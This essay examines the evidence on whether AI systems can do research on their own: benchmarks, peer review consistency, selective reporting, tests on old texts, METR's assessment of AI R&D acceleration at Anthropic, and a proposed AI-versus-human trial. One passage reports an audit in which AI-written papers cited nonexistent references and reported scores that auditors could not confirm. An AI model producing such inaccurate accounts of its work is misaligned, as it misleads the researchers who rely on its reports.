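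However, solving a problem and creating a theory can overlap. In the 1830s, Évariste Galois worked on the old question of which equations can be solved with arithmetic and roots. His answer introduced the theory of groups, which physicists now use to classify particles. A proof can grow into a theory if other people find more uses for its ideas. It is too early to know whether that will happen with OpenAI's new code, which people or other models would first have to understand well enough to reuse.

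The proofs weaken one objection by showing that training on known mathematics can lead to surprising new methods when a checker can recognise success. They barely weaken Patel's objection about theories of nature, because when a theory like Copernicus's is first published, no checker can tell whether it is better than one like Ptolemy's.

### Does it matter if most progress is incremental?

Anthropic argues instead that AI research rarely needs a new theory as radical as Copernicus's. *When AI builds itself* names the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as one of the few recent ideas that changed the whole field, and says such ideas come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at that kind of work. So even if Claude never develops good research taste, Anthropic expects progress to speed up,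 with people choosing the directions and AI doing nearly everything else.

That is plausible for AI research, where results come quickly and bigger models are often better. It fits less well with fields that are stuck because nobody knows what to measure. Anthropic estimates that choosing a direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were 5%, and people did it no faster than they do now, research could still go up to 20 times as fast under Amdahl's law. But its share of the work is a poor guide to its importance. Most improvements to language models since 2017 have been improvements to Transformers, and without the Transformer, researchers would have been improving a worse architecture.

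Anthropic also concedes that people still choose which problems matter, and says it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods could ever give a model that ability. It describes a future, which it thinks unlikely, in which more computing and data don't produce the judgement of a great researcher. Further progress, it says, might require a new architecture to replace the Transformer. AI research would then depend on one of the rare ideas that Anthropic considers a small part of progress.

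## What evidence would show that AI can do research end to end?

Anthropic expects people to keep choosing the directions of AI research for now, so a project counts as end to end only if the AI chose its own direction. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* sets a strict standard, requiring the AI system to drive the work from hypothesis to paper. People may pick the broad field and provide access to a laboratory, but they "cannot quietly supply the central idea". AlphaEvolve falls just short of this standard. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. A computer can verify the result, but people chose the problem, wrote the program that scored each attempt and decided that the result mattered.

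*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, applies a similar standard. It places The AI Scientist below the threshold for AI-led research because people still have to check whether its results are valid and new.

People on both sides of the debate cite five main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | How well a model does on fixed tasks, and how fast models are improving | Whether it could have chosen the task or the measure of success |
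| Accepted papers | That a few reviewers thought a paper was good enough | Whether the findings are true, and how many other papers failed |
| Expert grading of unpublished questions | Whether the work makes progress on a question with no published answer | How often the system succeeds, unless there are many questions |
| Independently confirmed discoveries | That a particular finding is true | Who had the idea, and how many attempts it took |
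| Measured speed-up of a research programme | Whether AI helps a real organisation progress faster | Whether AI does whole projects or helps people do them |

Benchmarks are good for comparing models, but even these comparisons depend on the scaffold. *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated*, an online guide, describes a test of biomedical data analysis in which Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.9 out of 100 with one scaffold and 73.3 with another. Opus 4.7 and the model before it differed by only 3.8 points. Ríos-García and colleagues found that scaffolds hardly mattered, but they compared only two simple ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. One likely reason is that a benchmark can't separate models that solve nearly all of it, and harder tasks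 take longer to write and check.

### How reliable is peer review?

Conferences judge open-ended work, so an accepted paper looks like better evidence than a benchmark score. A paper by The AI Scientist passed review at a workshop. Kirgis and colleagues mention a case at a higher level, in which ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi. However, people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

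The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how much such decisions depend on luck. In 2014 they sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions, they repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

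Committees reject most papers, so they would often agree by chance, which makes a disagreement rate of 23% less impressive than it sounds. If two committees each accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would disagree on only 35% of all papers, and each would reject 77% of the other's choices. Real committees do better than that, but not by much. They agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A talk or spotlight for an AI paper would therefore add little to the evidence from its acceptance.

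Cortes and Lawrence also checked what happened to the 2014 papers over the next seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. The lack of correlation among accepted papers may be partly due to their similar scores, which make any relation harder to detect. Still, an accepted paper is decent evidence that a system can do competent work, but weak evidence that it can do important work.

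Passing peer review isn't strong evidence that a paper's findings are true. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments, but not to verify every line. The Scripps-hosted guide describes an audit of 15 papers from each of five AI systems. The auditors could confirm the reported scores in only 42% of one system's papers, and 21% of one system's references didn't exist. The auditors had a stake in the outcome, because they had built the system that did best.

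### Reporting only the successes

AI can write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many of them, announce the acceptances and keep quiet about the rest. The 2021 experiment gives an idea of how well this would work. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time. Suppose a developer has ten papers that are about as good as the typical reject. The chance that a new committee accepts at least one is

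1 − (1 − 0.149)^10 ≈ 0.80

If ten companies submit one paper each and only one is accepted, the public will probably hear only about that one. This can mislead people even if nobody is dishonest.

The remedy is to publish the number of attempts. Sakana disclosed how many manuscripts it had submitted to the workshop, so outsiders could judge the result. Researchers at Chalmers reported their robot laboratory's failed predictions along with the correct ones, which makes its successes much easier to interpret.

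### How many projects are enough?

The shadow evaluations avoid selective reporting, but they covered only two questions. If a system succeeds on each project with probability p, it fails n independent projects in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% limit is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A system that fails on both of two questions could still have a true success rate as high as 78%, since a system with that rate would fail both about one time in twenty. After 30 failures with no successes, the upper limit falls to about 10%. Likewise, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true rate as low as 5%.

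The two rejections are too few to rule out much. Thirty runs on one question wouldn't solve this problem, since that question might be unusually hard for the agent. The graders' comments and the logs are more informative because they show what went wrong, much of it in both projects.

Each question also needs more than one grader, because one author's verdict on an agent's paper is a noisy measurement. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention a survey in which coauthors ranked the papers they had written together and disagreed on their relative merits about a third of the time.

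### True, but whose idea?

*How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* ranks laboratory confirmation as the strongest evidence, and it surely is the strongest evidence that a claim is true, since good writing can't make a drug work. But confirmation usually covers one finding, while a research paper makes many claims. In one of the few attempts to check them all, scientists checked 102 statements from three reports by an AI system called Kosmos and judged 79.4% to be supported. That is quite good for single statements, but a conclusion that needed five of them would hold only 32% of the time if the errors were independent.

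A true finding may also be old. A language model has read far more than any reviewer, so it could repeat an idea from an obscure paper without anyone noticing. Testing it on unpublished questions reduces this risk, provided the researchers haven't already described their answer in a talk or an early draft. Testing it in an invented world, such as ARIA's, removes the risk almost completely, but discoveries made there are of no use outside the test.

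The human contribution is harder to establish afterwards. Someone may have suggested the question, written the scoring rule, or picked the one interesting result from two hundred. Each of these takes a few minutes and may be the most important decision in the project. The only good way to find out is to record every message people send to the system and every result they decide not to publish.

### Models trained only on old texts

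Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on texts up to 1911 and testing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The cutoff would keep the theory out of the training data.

Researchers at the universities of Zurich and Cologne have built models of roughly this kind, called Ranke-4B, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. They built them to study how people in the past thought, not to run Hassabis's test, but the models show how hard that test would be. Each has 4 billion weights and learned from about 80 billion tokens, while leading models learn from tens of trillions. A model that small would probably fail because it is bad at physics in general, so its failure wouldn't be evidence of whether a stronger one could make discoveries. There may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a stronger one.

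A success would be very impressive if the training data contained no later text. This is hard to guarantee, because reprints of old books often have modern introductions and library catalogues contain wrong dates.

Hassabis's cut-off date also leaves the model less to discover. By 1907 Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he predicted that gravity bends light. The model could read about both in his papers, so it would be finishing a project he had started, which it would have to start on its own if the cut-off were 1904.

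The wording of the question can also give away part of the answer. Only someone who knows the answer would choose the two clues in "Find a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity and explains Mercury's orbit." If physicists in 1911 had a thousand open puzzles, pointing to the right one would give the model about 10 bits of help by the measure used in *Priced Guidance*. A fairer test would ask the model which puzzles deserve work, repeat this for many dates, and include puzzles that led nowhere.

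Hindsight can also lead graders to give a vague idea too much credit. In 1870 the mathematician William Clifford suggested that matter might consist of variations in the curvature of space. This sounds like general relativity to a modern reader, but it gave nobody a way to calculate an orbit. Graders should therefore require a derivation, such as one that gives the right orbit for Mercury.

### Is AI already speeding up a whole research programme?

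Researchers can also study an AI company as a whole instead of grading individual papers. The most thorough attempt is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that over eleven weeks Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

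Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or three times. The main public evidence is that an index combining many benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

That figure depends heavily on how the index is built. Ability has no natural unit, so whether two steps on the scale are equally large depends on how one assumes the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about as well, give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On the other hand, the unreleased models make it much less plausible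 that the rise was a single jump when Mythos appeared. Someone who saw only the public models could explain the rise that way, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Even a real acceleration might have causes other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer. A better training method can speed up progress whether people or AI invent it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause at Anthropic. It estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

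Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Earlier disclosures had the same problem. According to Brinsa, Anthropic stated in its public report in August that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two, but in the private version that it plausibly had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

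Staff members' own impressions of how much AI speeds them up are weak evidence. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the polls may be about right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Suppose better algorithms contribute a to the rate of progress and growing training compute contributes c. If c stays the same and the total doubles, algorithmic progress has to rise from a to 2a + c, which is an increase by a factor of

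2 + c/a

Algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast if compute contributes half as much as algorithms, and 3 times as fast if they contribute equally. Allowing for some doubt about the overall speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so with computing held fixed, labour has to increase 4 to 9 times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the required increase in labour is now about 10 times. Each step adds uncertainty, and Cotra says that substantially more or less is plausible.

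But even a tenfold speed-up could happen without AI finishing any project on its own, because people could still choose every direction without slowing the work much. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. If an agent can now program it in minutes, the company will test far more ideas, but people may still come up with them. Staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training, but most of what METR reports is about AI helping people, and its evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers.

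### A test that both sides could accept

A convincing test would compare AI with people on many open questions, under the same limits, with every result published.

Sixty research groups, in fields from machine learning to yeast biology, would each supply a question from an unpublished project. For each question, an AI system and a team of two experienced researchers would each get six months and $150,000, including salaries. The test would run for months because a contest of a few days would favour the AI, since AI agents' progress tends to level off sooner than people's. In a second set of 60 projects, both sides would be told only the field and would choose their own questions.

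A neutral organisation registers all the projects in advance. Technicians carry out physical experiments for both sides from written instructions. They may repair equipment, but they can't give advice. Everything that people write to the AI goes into a public log. Each side has to submit one paper per project, even if nothing worked.

An editor puts all the papers into the same format. Two panels of experts, who didn't supply the question, then compare each pair without knowing which paper came from the AI, and a third panel settles disagreements. They could use the five criteria in *AutoResearch AI*, which are novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance (whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence). The panels also guess which paper is the AI's. If they usually guess right, the blinding has failed and their preferences deserve less weight. Other laboratories repeat the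 main experiment from each paper, and auditors read both sides' records to see how well each side tested its ideas.

If the two sides were equally good, the AI would win 39 or more of 60 comparisons less than 2% of the time. If it were good enough to win 70% of them on average, it would reach 39 about five times in six. Both sides could therefore agree beforehand on what the results would mean:

- If the AI wins at least 39 comparisons on the set questions, and its findings replicate at least as often, critics should accept that it answers research questions better than teams like these.
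- If it also wins at least 39 when it chooses the question, they should accept that it can do research end to end, at least on this scale.
- If it wins 21 or fewer in either set, optimists should accept that people are still better at that kind of work.
- Anything from 22 to 38 leaves the matter open.

None of this would show whose work moves a field forward. Testing that would require publishing all the papers under neutral names and having a new panel check, five years later, which findings had held up and which methods other researchers had adopted. The AI system would be badly out of date by then, but the follow-up would still be worth doing because it would show whether the panels' early verdicts predict later usefulness. If they do, researchers could use early verdicts to judge the next system without waiting another five years.

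To test pattern-based training, the organisers could enter a second copy of the AI, identical except that it never practised research patterns. With three entrants and 120 projects, the research would cost $54 million. If the copy trained on patterns did no better than the other in fields missing from its training, that would cast doubt on the claim that the training transfers to new fields, even if both copies beat the human teams.
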